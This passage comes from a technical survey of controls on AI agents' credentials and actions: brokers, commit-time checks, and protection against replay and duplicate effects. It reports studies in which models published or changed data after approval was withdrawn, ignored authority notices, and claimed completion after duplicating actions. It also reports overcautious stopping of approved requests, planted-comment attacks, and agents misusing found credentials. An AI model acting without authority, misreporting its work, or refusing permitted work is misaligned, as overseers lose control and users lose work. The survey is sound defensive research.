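| Revocation reaches services late | Very short lifetimes | Services that cache decisions still lag |
| Token theft | DPoP | Theft of the token and its key together |
| Approvers stop reading, or the agent avoids them | Limits on requests; test requests | Human error |
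| Agent invents a good reason | Ignore the reason | None, if built as specified |
| Several agents combine their access | Compare activity across agents | New deployments have no baseline yet |
| Tampering with the log | Keep the log in a separate system | Attack on both the broker and the log |
| Malicious input to the policy engine | Strict data types | Low, if built correctly |
| Staff create a way around the broker in an outage | Refuse by default; emergency access needs two people | A matter of governance |
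| Someone impersonates an approver | Hardware keys; signed approvals | Theft of the approver's key |
| Agent goes around the broker | Network blocks; isolated vault | Machines with broad network access |

Hartman rates only the takeover of the delivery point as critical. He cites a March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a gateway that holds companies' keys for many AI providers, as a reason to keep keys away from AI software. The attackers put credential-stealing code into LiteLLM's published packages. Hartman says they stole more than 300 gigabytes of data, affecting about 500,000 corporate identities. But the attack is also a warning about brokers, which would be valuable to attackers for the same reason LiteLLM was.

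Hartman responds by separating the component that decides on requests from the one that delivers credentials, so a compromised decision point can't read the keys. But an attacker who controls the decision point can still sign approvals and, with one cooperating agent, collect the tokens that the delivery point issues for them. Hartman expects requests that need a person's approval to stay out of the attacker's reach. This is true only if the delivery point also verifies the person's own signed response.

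The delay matters less for a job like J-17. He and Yu measured a typical addition of 28.2 milliseconds for a Kubernetes change and 136.9 for an AWS firewall change, including 85.3 to check the live system. They report 46.7 milliseconds for obtaining an AWS credential in their tables but 105.2 in their text, so the totals may be inaccurate. Even twice the delay would be trivial for a release. It would matter for an agent that makes thousands of small changes, and the prototype peaked at 240 AWS requests per second before AWS began refusing them.

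An outage is more serious. As He and Yu acknowledge, agents can't make any changes if the broker stops, so they recommend running copies in several data centres. Hartman says token minting avoids a single point of failure because agents call services directly. But with 60-second tokens and no renewal, agents would lose access within a minute of the broker failing. Hartman's broker must also stop issuing credentials if the log is unavailable. Hartman accepts these stoppages because otherwise agents would keep working with nobody checking them.

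The broker can also become a confused deputy because, as with SPT-Txn, an agent that reads the planted comment early enough can ask for beta from the start. If the decision point rates this as low-risk, it approves the request immediately, and the broker attaches a real key to a request that neither Ana nor Ben wanted. Hartman would watch for requests that don't fit the agent's habits or task, but this may not catch a coding agent that often publishes to beta. He and Yu say their proof does not cover whether the approved change is safe, and they leave that to the admission service.

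Silverlock handles this better because a person or a trusted system sets the task's ceiling before the agent reads anything. If J-17's template names only production, the agent cannot get access to beta, no matter what it reads or when. A misled agent can still do harm within the ceiling, for example by publishing release 2.4 while engineers are halfway through moving the production database. Ana and Ben approved that request, so the broker will forward it unless it first checks the state of the live system, as He and Yu's broker does.

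## The case for checking authority when the action takes effect

He and Yu's broker checks the live system before it uses a credential, but the service applies the change a moment later. Suppose the broker confirms at 10:03 that both approvals for J-17 are in order. While it obtains a credential and forwards the request, Ben learns of a security flaw in release 2.4 and withdraws his approval. The deployment service then publishes the release to customers without his approval, even though the token was genuine, its digest matched the request, and the broker's decision was correct given the facts it had.

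A token or a broker's approval records an earlier decision, but the harm happens when a service applies the change. The preprint *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) argues that the service must therefore check current authority in the same indivisible step that applies the change. Authority then cannot be withdrawn between the check and the change. The paper calls this approach commit-time authorization, after the database term for making a change permanent.

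### How a correct decision goes stale

A time-of-check to time-of-use gap is the interval between a check and the action that relies on it. Agents can lengthen this gap, because a model may work on other steps between reading an approval and acting on it. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) proposed merging the check and the action into a single tool call, so that the model does no reasoning in between. This shortens the gap, but closes it only if the service also treats the check and the action as one step.

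A decision can become outdated even if nobody revokes anything. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) describes a team that may spend 10 credits a day and has already spent 9. Two agents each ask to transfer 1 credit, from different accounts. The policy engine checks each request against the 9 credits spent so far and allows both, which takes the team to 11. Preventing simultaneous changes to the same account would not help, because the transfers involve different accounts. The budget may also run out while a transfer waits for a person to approve it. Peng and Wu's system either reserves the credits in advance or checks the budget again immediately before the transfer.

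Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested the gap between checking authorization and writing the change in PostgreSQL, a widely used database. They scripted sixteen kinds of infrastructure change, such as deleting a file or granting a role, and had a second program alter the facts at the last moment. When a separate service checked the authorization before the database wrote the change, 9.1% of attempts ended in an unsafe write. That is one in eleven, and the test had eleven conditions, so the condition in which the authorization disappeared seems to have caused an unsafe write every time. When the database tested all the listed conditions as part of the write, none of 3,520 attempts was unsafe.

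In those runs, the second program acted at the worst possible moment. When the timing was random, the separate check let through at most 0.5%. Accidents may be rare in such a short gap between check and action, but a slow service lengthens the gap, and an attacker may be able to choose when to act.

### The five parts of a justification

Under commit-time authorization, the service asks for a complete justification, which can have five parts. For J-17 they could be:

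| Part | What must be true at the moment of the change | In J-17 |
|---|---|---|
| Live grant | Nobody has withdrawn the approval, and it has not expired | Ana's and Ben's approvals still stand |
| Current premises | The facts on which the approvers relied have not changed | The build of release 2.4 is the one they saw |
| Finished dependencies | Any work that had to come first is complete | The required tests have finished |
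| Exact binding | The approval covers precisely this effect | Publish release 2.4 to `web/production` |
| Eligible path | The run or branch of work making the request may still act | Nobody has cancelled or replaced this run |

Each part is a signed statement from the system responsible for that fact. For example, the approval service signs the statement about approvals, and the test system signs the one about tests. Every policy must require a grant and an exact binding, and can require the other parts where they matter. The binding matters even if nothing changes after the approval. In 12 of the 17 product advisories that Santos-Grueiro collected, the product did something the approval had never covered.

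A set of statements offered together is a candidate. An agent may hold several, for instance because two people approved the same change at different times. The service allows the change only if at least one candidate passes every required test by itself:

allowed ⇔ ∃J [ live(J) ∧ current(J) ∧ finished(J) ∧ exact(J) ∧ eligible(J) ]

Here J stands for a candidate, ∃ means "there is at least one", and ∧ means "and". The service evaluates the formula on the facts at the moment of the change. An outdated candidate doesn't block the change if another one is complete, so an agent that holds both an old approval and a fresh one can act on the fresh one.

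### Why approvals must not be combined

Two approvals that are each inadequate can look adequate when someone combines parts of them. In Santos-Grueiro's example, a ticket's version number rises with each edit. An approver gives approval 3 at version 7 and, after an edit, approval 4 at version 8. The approver later withdraws approval 4 but leaves approval 3 in place.

| Evidence | Is the approval live? | Does the version match the current one, 8? |
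|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 alone | Yes | No, it matches version 7 |
| Approval 4 alone | No | Yes |
| Approval 3's grant with approval 4's version | Yes | Yes |

A service that checks the parts separately accepts the mixture in the last row because the grant is live and the version is current. But no live approval covers the current version of the ticket, and the service hasn't confirmed that any one candidate is both live and current. In J-17, a service making the same mistake could combine an old approval of release 2.4 with the hash of a newer build whose approval Ben had withdrawn.

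To prevent this, each signed statement names the candidate it belongs to, and the service rejects any set whose names differ. If approval 4 were live again, the service would still reject the mixed set, but it would accept approval 4's own statements. Santos-Grueiro tested this with LangChain, a framework for building agents, and the mixed request went through only when the name comparison was switched off. He constructed all of his mixed cases, so they don't show how often such mixing happens in deployed systems.

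*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) also requires a single grant to cover everything an action does, and it adds a condition about the agent itself. Each grant lists the kinds of change to the agent that it allows, such as a new tool or a different model. If the coding agent acquires a network tool halfway through J-17 and the grant doesn't allow that, the monitor suspends the grant, even if the next request is well within the grant's limits.

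### What the proofs establish

Santos-Grueiro wrote his rules as a mathematical model and checked the proofs with Lean 4, software that verifies every step of a proof. The main safety result is that every change has a complete candidate at the moment the service applies it, no matter how people withdraw approvals, edit resources or cancel work between changes. If the policy also requires a premise, that candidate contains a live approval given at the resource's current version, so the mixture of approvals 3 and 4 can't authorize a change.

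The result depends on several assumptions. Every route to the change must pass through the check, and the check and the change must happen as a single indivisible step. The policy must list every fact that matters. The services that sign the statements must be honest, protect their keys and never reuse a candidate's name. Some of the 139 theorems are counterexamples showing that an unauthorized change can go through if the service relies on a check it made before a withdrawal, or if another program can write without going through the check.

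Lean did not check the Python services that Santos-Grueiro tested. The model also leaves out crashes and assumes the policy stays fixed, so the proofs don't cover a change from version 7 of a company's policy to version 8 while J-17 is running.

### Which facts the service should check

It is hard to ensure that the policy lists every relevant fact. The simplest approach is a version check, which refuses the request if anything about the resource has changed since the agent read it. Zheng and colleagues found that this was safe in their main test, but it blocked 80% of attempts in which the only change was harmless, such as a new audit note. When the database checked the specific conditions for the action, it blocked none of these. It safely completed 74.4% of all attempts, compared with 38.1% for the version check.

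But specific conditions protect only against dangers someone anticipated. Zheng and colleagues added five dangers missing from the list, including an approval that expired at the last moment and a file that another job had just started to use. The database applied the unsafe change every time. The version check would have stopped three of the five, because those three changed the same record.

The agent should not supply the version number. In the same experiments, models sometimes wrote a different number from the one they had read, and that number occasionally matched the new version. This let unsafe writes through in 4.9% of cases. When the software around the model recorded the number, no unsafe writes got through.

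A strict version check can also block an agent that is behaving well. In Santos-Grueiro's LangChain tests, all five models sent two edits together, both approved when the ticket was at version 7. The first edit moved the ticket to version 8, so the second edit's approval was out of date. LangChain's own approval step let the second edit through, but the protected service refused it. To allow both edits, a company has to say so in the approval.

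In *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, Shu (2026) tested commit-time checks on a broader set of 2,560 attacks. Shu's own check let through 25% of the harmful effects, and a reimplementation based on Santos-Grueiro's earlier monitor let through 44.5%. The attacks came from *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026), whose own system stopped all of them. That result is less impressive because Zheng and Yang wrote both the system and the attacks. Santos-Grueiro objects that the reimplementation uses a different policy and final service from his.

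Even so, the final check can miss a change made before the permit is created. In one of Zheng and Yang's example attacks, someone approves a payment to a merchant by name, and an intermediate program translates the name into an attacker's bank account. If the system creates the permit after the translation, the permit lists the attacker's account, and the payment passes the final check. Zheng and Yang therefore require signed evidence from a trusted directory that the account belongs to the merchant, because a service that doesn't check for this evidence will make the payment.

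### What agents do when an approval disappears

Services would have less need to check authority if agents reliably stopped when they lost permission. Santos-Grueiro tested whether they do, using 18 tasks that end in a lasting change on a local service. The agent's instructions permit a change only while the approval and the conditions it was based on still hold. After the agent's first preparation or write, the test withdraws the approval or changes another required fact. The agent then gets no signal, gets a notice with the reply to its preparation request, or can check a status tool.

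Each task runs with two different changes under each of these three arrangements, and twice with no change, once with the status tool and once without. That makes eight conditions. Santos-Grueiro ran them all against both an unprotected service and one with the commit-time check, which makes 16. With five models, the study has 18 × 16 × 5 = 1,440 runs. At the unprotected service, the models completed this many tasks without authority:

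| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's service refused 107 of its 288 runs under a rule against cyber misuse, which also blocks harmless security work. The remaining runs are a selected group, so they don't support a close comparison between Fable and the other models.

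The no-signal figures partly reflect the test's design, because the agents' ordinary tools could reveal only 14 of the 36 changes. An agent that finished its task after any of the other 22 was bound to act without authority. The 14 visible changes are a fairer test. GPT missed or ignored 8 of them, Sonnet 9, Qwen 11 and Gemma 13. Fable answered 11 of these cases and completed 6 of those without authority.

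Notices helped every model, but only if they arrived before the model sent the write. In 12 of Qwen's 15 unauthorized completions with a notice, it had sent the write together with the preparation request, before any notice could reach it. The status tool helped mainly GPT, which checked it after the change in 34 of 36 runs. Sonnet did so in 12, and Qwen never did. Even an agent that checks its authority can act on outdated information, because that authority can change between the check and the action.

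Another of Santos-Grueiro's tests explicitly flagged requests whose authority was no longer valid, so the models didn't have to check this themselves. They only had to choose between committing and stopping. Qwen committed 207 of the 215 flagged requests. GPT committed only 4, but it also stopped all 54 requests that had nothing wrong with them, asking for another check that the test didn't allow. A cautious model may therefore prevent some unauthorized changes but also block work that people had approved.

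### Publishing code after a withdrawal

The test closest to J-17 used OpenHands, a platform for coding agents. The agents fixed two old bugs in Requests, a Python library, then tested the code and published it. Santos-Grueiro's release service controlled separate approvals for production and staging. In some runs, the service withdrew the production approval after the agent had read it. The instructions named a command for checking the approval and told the agent to publish to staging if it lost permission for production.

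When the service checked only that the target code was unchanged, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to production in all 12 runs after their approval was withdrawn. When the service also checked the approval, none of their production writes went through after a withdrawal, and all 12 writes with a valid approval did. In the 12 runs with this added check and a silent withdrawal, the three models published to staging 11 times and stopped once. None of them checked the approval before first trying to publish. Qwen and Gemma mostly failed to finish the work, so their runs provide little evidence about either setup.

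All the code that GPT, Fable and Sonnet published passed its tests, including the 12 unauthorized releases. Tests of the code can't detect that an agent acted without authority, and neither can a benchmark that looks only at the result. Santos-Grueiro also used three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, which scores an agent by comparing the final database with the expected one. He withdrew the customer's permission just before the agent made its first change. Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet each made the change in all three runs and received full marks. With the commit-time check, none of these changes went through.

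In the protected runs, the service applies the same rule that Santos-Grueiro uses to judge its actions, so a violation could appear only if the code had a fault. The absence of violations in those runs is therefore evidence that he built the check correctly. The unprotected runs are better evidence of why a company might want the check.

The runs also show what agents do after a refusal, which the design did not settle in advance. In the 18-task study, the agent could legitimately recover in 42 of each model's protected runs, for example by renewing an outdated fact. GPT did so in 30, Fable in 29, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9. What an agent does next may depend on the reason given for the refusal. Zheng and colleagues blocked smaller models' requests in cases where no retry was safe. The models retried 48.2% of the time when they were told only that the version had changed and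 were given a possibly outdated copy of the record. They retried 1.6% of the time when they were told which condition had failed and shown its current value.

### The delay and the work for services

If the approvals and the resource are in the same database, the check adds almost no time. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, a write that checked its conditions typically took 0.19 milliseconds, about the same as one without a check.

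The check takes longer if the approvals are in another service. Santos-Grueiro measured typical times of 47 to 57 milliseconds for the whole sequence of checking the evidence, obtaining permission from the approval service and making the change. His own software, CommitGate, took on average less than a millisecond longer than a simpler program that did the same job. That extra time is due to his evidence format and doesn't include the time needed to contact the approval service. Either delay would be trivial for J-17.

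Changing the services is a bigger obstacle. Many web services already support a request that takes effect only if the resource is still at a given version, but this doesn't help when the approval is gone and the resource is unchanged. Someone has to rebuild the service so that it checks the approval in the same step as it makes the change. In the OpenHands tests, the release service could do this because it kept the record of approvals in the same Git repository as the code, and Git can check and update several records together. A company can rebuild its own deployment service this way, but it can't rebuild a service that its payment processor runs.

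The check may need little code. Santos-Grueiro needed about 100 lines on top of a shared base for each of three test services, though he had built those services himself. In 96 scripted runs, a service that performed the full check on its own, without CommitGate, stopped the same 12 unauthorized changes as one with CommitGate in front of it. CommitGate gave clearer reasons for some refusals, but a company can't buy the protection as an add-on without changing the service. As with a broker, the company also has to close every other route, such as an old administrator's key that can still publish to production without the check.

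### When another service holds the approval

An indivisible check is difficult when one service holds the approvals and another applies the change. The deployment service can ask the approval service whether Ben's approval stands, but Ben can withdraw it as soon as the answer is on its way. Santos-Grueiro's compromise is a single-use reservation:

1. The approval service checks a complete candidate.
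2. It issues a signed reservation for the exact effect, with the version of the resource, an expiry time and a one-time number.
3. The deployment service verifies the reservation. In one step, it records the number as used and applies the change.

The reservation survives a withdrawal until it expires. If its lifetime is τ and each service's clock is within ε of a common time, then

time of use ≤ time of issue + τ + 2ε

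With a one-second reservation and clocks accurate to 10 milliseconds, the release could go out up to 1.02 seconds after the approval service issued the reservation, even if Ben withdrew his approval or somebody cancelled the run in the meantime. Santos-Grueiro tested this with scripted clock steps. A reservation issued at step 10 was due to expire at step 12, and the approver withdrew the approval at step 11. The service still accepted the reservation at step 12 and refused it at step 13.

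In 300 runs with separate approval and ticket services, reservations stopped every unauthorized change. Asking both services again before the write caught approvals that someone had already withdrawn, but missed those withdrawn after the services answered. But every withdrawal in these runs came before the approval service issued the reservation, so the runs did not test the period when a reservation is most vulnerable. The prototypes also did not meet one assumption of the proof about approvals 3 and 4, because the statement about the ticket used the version the agent had observed.

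Other designs differ in how late a withdrawal can block a request. In *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026), a withdrawal can block a request until the system submits it to the outside service. After that, the withdrawal stops only later requests. Zheng and Yang have the final service check for withdrawals again when it receives a permit. This would catch Ben's change of mind within the second, but the service needs up-to-date withdrawal records. When Santos-Grueiro ran Zheng and Yang's software, it also accepted a permit for version 7 of a ticket that had reached version 8, though his reservations would refuse such a permit.

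A shorter reservation limits the damage from a late withdrawal but may expire before the agent can use it. With sixteen simultaneous requests for different resources, one test program was so slow that almost none succeeded within 100 milliseconds. When each request had its own process, about 96% succeeded within 100 milliseconds and nearly all within 300 milliseconds. When all sixteen requests were for the same resource, only one succeeded, because the first change gave the resource a new version. A longer reservation would not help the other fifteen, and it would give the agent more time to act on an approval that had been withdrawn.

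## What stops an authorization from being used twice

If the coding agent sends a request at 10:03 to publish release 2.4 and gets no reply, a second attempt could exceed its approval, because Ana and Ben approved only one publication. To prevent that, the company can bind the token to a key, have services record which tokens they have accepted, or count every use of the approval. The table shows what happens if it uses only one of these measures.

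| Event | Key-bound token | Single-use token | Record kept against the approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief sends a copied token from another machine | Refused | Accepted, if the thief acts before the agent | One publication at most, if the service recognises repeats |
| The agent sends the same token again | Accepted | Refused | The same |
| The agent gets a new token for the same approval | Accepted | Accepted | The same |

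### Binding the token to a key

With DPoP, the agent signs a new proof for every request, using the key tied to its token. The proof covers the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. Fett and colleagues require the service to reject any proof that doesn't match the request or is older than a short limit, preferably seconds or minutes. A thief who captures both the token and the proof can send them only to the same address, with the same method, until that limit passes. If the service also stores the identifiers of recent proofs, the thief can't reuse a proof that the agent has already used.

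The proof doesn't cover the message body, so someone who intercepts the request could change the release number in the body and forward the request with the same proof. Fett and colleagues accept this to keep DPoP simple, and rely on TLS, the encryption that protects web connections, to keep the message intact.

Mutual TLS ties the token to the connection. Normally only the server proves its identity when a connection opens. *RFC 8705* describes a scheme in which the agent also presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The issuer puts a SHA-256 hash of that certificate in the token. The service compares this hash with the certificate used on the connection and must refuse the request if they differ. There is no separate proof to steal, and TLS protects everything sent over the connection, including the body. However, the service has to ask for the certificate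 before it sees the token, so it must know in advance which addresses need one.

Neither method helps if the thief controls the agent's machine. A hardware module can stop the thief from copying the key, but the thief can still use the module to sign requests while the machine is online. With DPoP, the thief can also prepare proofs dated in the future and use them later on another machine. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who makes proofs on a work computer and takes them home to avoid the bank's audit controls. A service can prevent this by requiring each proof to include an unpredictable value that the service issued recently. Even without this requirement, the token hash limits the damage, because proofs made for J-17's token stop working when the token expires at 10:10.

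Key binding also doesn't stop a misled agent from reusing an authorization, because the agent signs with its own key. It doesn't stop an honest retry either. Fett and colleagues recommend a new proof for every retry, so the agent's second attempt to publish release 2.4 has a new identifier and passes every check.

### Remembering which tokens services have accepted

A service can instead accept each token only once. It stores the token's identifier in a list, called a replay cache, and refuses any later request with the same identifier. Coetzee calls for such a cache in SPT-Txn, in addition to the eight checks. The cache can forget an identifier when the token expires, because the time check will then refuse the token anyway. Its size is therefore:

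identifiers to remember = tokens accepted per second × seconds for which each token is valid

At 200 tokens a second, each valid for 10 minutes, services have to remember 200 × 600 = 120,000 token identifiers. If they allow three minutes' leeway for clocks that disagree, the total rises to 156,000. Storing each identifier as a 32-byte hash would take about 4 megabytes, or 5 with the leeway, so memory is not the problem.

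Every enforcement point must share the list of used tokens. If the deployment service runs on four servers and each keeps its own list, the same token works once on each server, and the agent can publish four times. Fett and colleagues acknowledge that strict single use may be impractical when several servers share no data. The service must also look up the identifier and store it in one indivisible step, or two copies that arrive together will both pass. Sharing the list makes the service depend on a database for every request, when it could otherwise check a signed token on its own. If that database restarts empty, up to 120,000 used tokens could work again. The service could refuse all tokens issued before the restart, but this would block honest agents until they obtained new ones.

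Single use also gives weak protection against theft. A thief who copies a bearer token and uses it before the agent does can publish once. The agent's request then fails, which at least gives the company a reason to investigate.

When only the reply is lost, the agent has a used token and no result. If it sends the token again, the service refuses it, and the agent may not be able to determine from the refusal whether the release went out. The agent's obvious next step is to ask the issuer for another token, which the issuer grants because the agent is known and the approval is valid.

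### One approval, several tokens

*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calls this semantic replay and illustrates it with a payment. A user confirms one transfer of $500. The issuer creates a single-use token and the transfer succeeds, but the acknowledgement is lost. The agent asks again, and an issuer that tracks only the first token creates a second one. The payment service has no record of the new identifier, so it transfers another $500. A total of $1,000 has left the account, even though the service accepted each token only once.

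Xu and colleagues' system, CapLease, counts uses of the approval instead of uses of the token. It defines an authorization instance as:

authorization instance = (action, confirmation, budget)

The action covers the user, the operation, its complete arguments and the target. The confirmation is the identifier of the event in which the user agreed, and the budget is the number of times the action may happen. The action alone would not be enough to identify an approval, because a user may want to send the same person $500 twice. If the user confirms each transfer, the two confirmations have different identifiers, so CapLease allows both. Two requests based on one confirmation lead to the same record in a ledger, a durable database of approvals and their uses.

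Preventing a duplicate transfer depends on the software that asks for confirmation. If a retry makes it ask the user again as though the request were new, she may agree because she thinks the first transfer failed. The ledger then holds two confirmations and allows two transfers.

The ledger gives each permitted use a slot, which passes through three states:

1. Issued: the ledger creates a single record for the action and confirmation, with one slot for the $500 transfer. If the agent asks again, it gets the existing record.
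2. Prepared: just before the transfer, the ledger marks the slot as prepared in one indivisible step and assigns it a stable key. If several copies of the agent try at once, only one succeeds.
3. Committed: the software that runs the agent calls the payment service with the stable key. The service returns a receipt containing the same key, and the ledger marks the slot as committed.

The key is

stable key = hash( record identifier ‖ slot number ‖ tool )

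None of these values comes from a token, so every retry has the same key. If the acknowledgement is lost, the slot stays prepared and the software repeats the call. A payment service that stores keys matches the repeat to the original call and returns the original result without moving more money. Engineers call such a key an idempotency key, because an operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once.

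A user can cancel the transfer only while the slot is in the issued state. After preparation, CapLease continues to retry until it has a result. If the agent delegates the transfer, the other agent's share comes out of the same budget, so the two agents can't each spend it. Under these rules,

effects ≤ uses prepared ≤ slots issued ≤ budget

The first inequality holds only if the outside service honours the key.

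The ledger must also match calls that do the same thing but are written differently. Xu and colleagues tested this on 324 pairs of calls with the same effect and 324 pairs with different effects. Rules written for each tool reduced the share of equivalent pairs that passed as separate actions from 13.9% to 0.9%, without matching any of the pairs with different effects. Each remaining miss gives the agent an extra use of the approval.

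### How often agents ask again

Xu and colleagues measured how often agents cause semantic replay. They tested three families of models on 282 high-risk actions, each with four kinds of uncertain outcome, and ran every combination three times. In 4,036 of the 10,152 runs (39.8%), the agent requested an equivalent action again.

| Uncertain outcome | Runs with an equivalent repeat request |
|---|---|
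| Lost acknowledgement | 58.0% |
| Timeout | 46.0% |
| Ambiguous result | 31.0% |
| Delegation or restart | 24.0% |

The rates for the three families ranged from 36% to 44%, so the result doesn't come from a single model. An issuer that tracked only token identifiers gave the agent a new token each time it requested one.

These are rates of repeat requests, and agents that can check what happened cause far fewer duplicate effects. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, counted duplicate effects in 25,930 runs with six simulated services. Li told the agents to perform each action exactly once, and most of the services let them look up the result. The six strongest models duplicated the action in only 0.5% of runs after a lost acknowledgement, but in 56% when the first request was still in progress and 74% when the network delivered one request twice. In 90% of all runs with a duplicate,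 the agent reported completing the task.

Checking before a retry can't always prevent an action from happening twice. Li proves this by comparing a case where the first request is lost with one where it is delayed but will still take effect. Every check gives the same answer in both cases until the delayed request arrives. An agent that always completes the task when the first request is lost must eventually resend it, so if the delayed request arrives after the agent resends, the action happens twice.

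The agent could wait out the longest possible delay, but Li notes that few services publish that limit. When delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours, software that waited an hour before checking produced exactly one effect in 84% of runs. The figure was 94% when every service accepted idempotency keys and software attached them automatically, and the average run took 1.5 simulated minutes instead of 50.

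### How other controls compare

Xu and colleagues also compared CapLease with other controls on 282 workflows. Three of those controls, Progent, PACT and AIRGuard, check whether an agent may take an action. Progent applies privilege rules, PACT tracks where each argument came from, and AIRGuard verifies authority just before the action. The table shows the share of workflows in which each kind of misuse succeeded.

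| Control | Unauthorized first action | Changed parameters | New token or grant for the same approval | Same token or grant used twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Authority check only | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ledger only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 11.0% | 17.0% | 100% | 100% |
| PACT | 1.4% | 3.2% | 100% | 100% |
| AIRGuard | 1.1% | 2.5% | 100% | 100% |
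| SUDP | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| CapLease with authority check | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Server Ledger | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The three authority checkers were not designed to count uses, so their failures in the last two columns are expected. The result for SUDP needs more explanation. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a broker, called a custodian, that holds the secret. The agent proposes an operation, and the user signs a hash of it together with a single-use random value. The custodian verifies the signature, uses up the random value and performs the operation. The user can set how many times the custodian may perform it, from once for a payment to no limit for reading an inbox.

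In Xu and colleagues' test, SUDP never let an agent use the same grant twice, but it allowed a fresh grant from the same confirmation in all 282 workflows. In SUDP as Yu and colleagues designed it, every fresh grant needs a new signature from the user. A person would therefore see the $500 request a second time and could refuse it, but only if she knew the first transfer had gone through. SUDP also lets another agent sign in the user's place, which makes the result more worrying because that agent might sign every repeat automatically.

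The ledger can only count actions that reach it, and whether they do depends on each tool being described accurately. In 9,584 security cases, Xu and colleagues recorded no unsafe execution when the tool descriptions and the records of where data came from were accurate. When they marked tools with side effects as read-only, 9,302 cases (97.1%) were unsafe. Treating outside text as the user's own instruction made 9,020 unsafe, while leaving out the organisation's policy affected only 141. Signing a description prevents tampering but does not correct a mistake by the person who wrote it. If somebody had listed J-17's publish tool as read-only, the authority check might let the agent publish without limit.

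### Services that don't recognise repeats

CapLease can prevent duplicate effects only if the service that applies the action honours the stable key. Xu and colleagues killed and restarted processes in 12,000 scripted sequences and found no duplicates when the service did so. With a service that ignored the key, a retry could repeat an action that had taken effect before its receipt arrived, while the ledger still showed one use.

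In Li's runs with faults, letting agents send a key with every write reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key after a delayed request caused a duplicate. The failures came from agents that sent no key the first time or invented a new one for the retry. But in Li's original set-up, only 2 of the 11 kinds of write that needed protection accepted a key, and Li thinks many real services may accept keys for even fewer.

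A model should not choose the key. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave models the correct key and a second key that offered no protection. GPT-5.6 Luna used the correct key in 39 of 40 decisions when the second key was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra made no mistakes in the same test. In CapLease the ledger assigns the key, so a misleading label has no effect.

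Keys that software computes from the request can fail too. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) derives each key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a period of time. With five-minute periods, two intended $500 transfers at 10:01 and 10:03 would have the same key, and the payment service would ignore the second. If the software recomputed the key for each attempt, a request at 10:04 and its retry at 10:06 would have different keys, and both could go through. CapLease avoids both errors because its key comes from the record of the approval.

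A gateway in front of the service can also keep the record. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires its gateway to treat requests with the same application identifier and key as one execution. This stops repeats that reach the gateway after it has recorded a result. But if it crashes after forwarding a request and before recording the result, the gateway, like the agent, can't determine whether the service acted.

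When a service doesn't accept idempotency keys, putting a condition on the request may not stop a retry from repeating the action. In J-17, for instance, the deployment service might publish release 2.4 only if production is running 2.3. Suppose the agent publishes 2.4 at 10:03 and the reply is lost. At 10:05, engineers find a fault and restore 2.3. When the agent retries at 10:06, the condition is met, and the service publishes the faulty release again. With a stable idempotency key, the service would recognise the retry and leave 2.3 in place.

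Otherwise, the company must either retry and risk repeating the action, or stop and risk leaving it undone until a person finds out what happened. For a $500 transfer, stopping is usually better. Keys also expire. In Liu and colleagues' test, the service guaranteed them for 24 hours, so a request from Friday retried on Monday would have no protection.

### Why the token can't keep count

Server Ledger, the last row in the comparison, is Xu and colleagues' second version of their system. CapLease gives the software that performs the action a signed statement of the action, budget and expiry time, while Server Ledger gives it only a reference and keeps the details on the server. Both versions prevented every repeat in the tests, including in 28,200 races in which one process tried to cancel an authorization while another tried to use it.

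The two were almost certain to do equally well, because they use the same records and follow the same steps. The comparison is therefore weak as an experiment, but it supports a strong argument that a server has to count uses and that someone has to check the count before the action. A signed token can specify that an approval is good for one use, but using the token doesn't change it, and a second token for the same approval would carry the same limit. For single-use actions, needing that check removes the main advantage of a self-contained token, which is that a service can verify it without contacting anyone.

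The signed details can still be useful when one company approves an action and another carries it out, because the second can check the target and arguments itself and refuse a wrong request before contacting the ledger. A company also doesn't need to use the ledger for every action. Xu and colleagues apply CapLease only to actions that a policy marks as high-risk, so the coding agent could read files with an ordinary token and use the ledger only to publish.

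The prototype is fast enough to be practical. It took 0.92 milliseconds on average to issue, prepare and commit a use, and handled 4,650 operations a second, far more than the 200 tokens a second in the earlier example. A ledger in another data centre would take longer to reach.

The deployment service is the best place to keep the count of uses, because it applies every publication and can record the stable key in the same step. An issuer can refuse a second token for the same approval, but it can't detect whether the agent used the first. A broker can count only the requests that pass through it, so it misses those that an administrator sends directly. For the $500 transfer, the company depends on the payment provider to accept a key and store it long enough to detect a repeat.

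## What keeps a token from being used outside its job

Lateral use means using a credential for a different task or at a different service from the one intended. Counting the uses of an approval doesn't help against it. Lateral use played a large part in two recent incidents. In 2025, thieves stole an AI chatbot's tokens and used them to copy its customers' records. In 2026, AI agents under test found other people's credentials and used them to break into a company unrelated to the test.

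### The Salesloft Drift thefts

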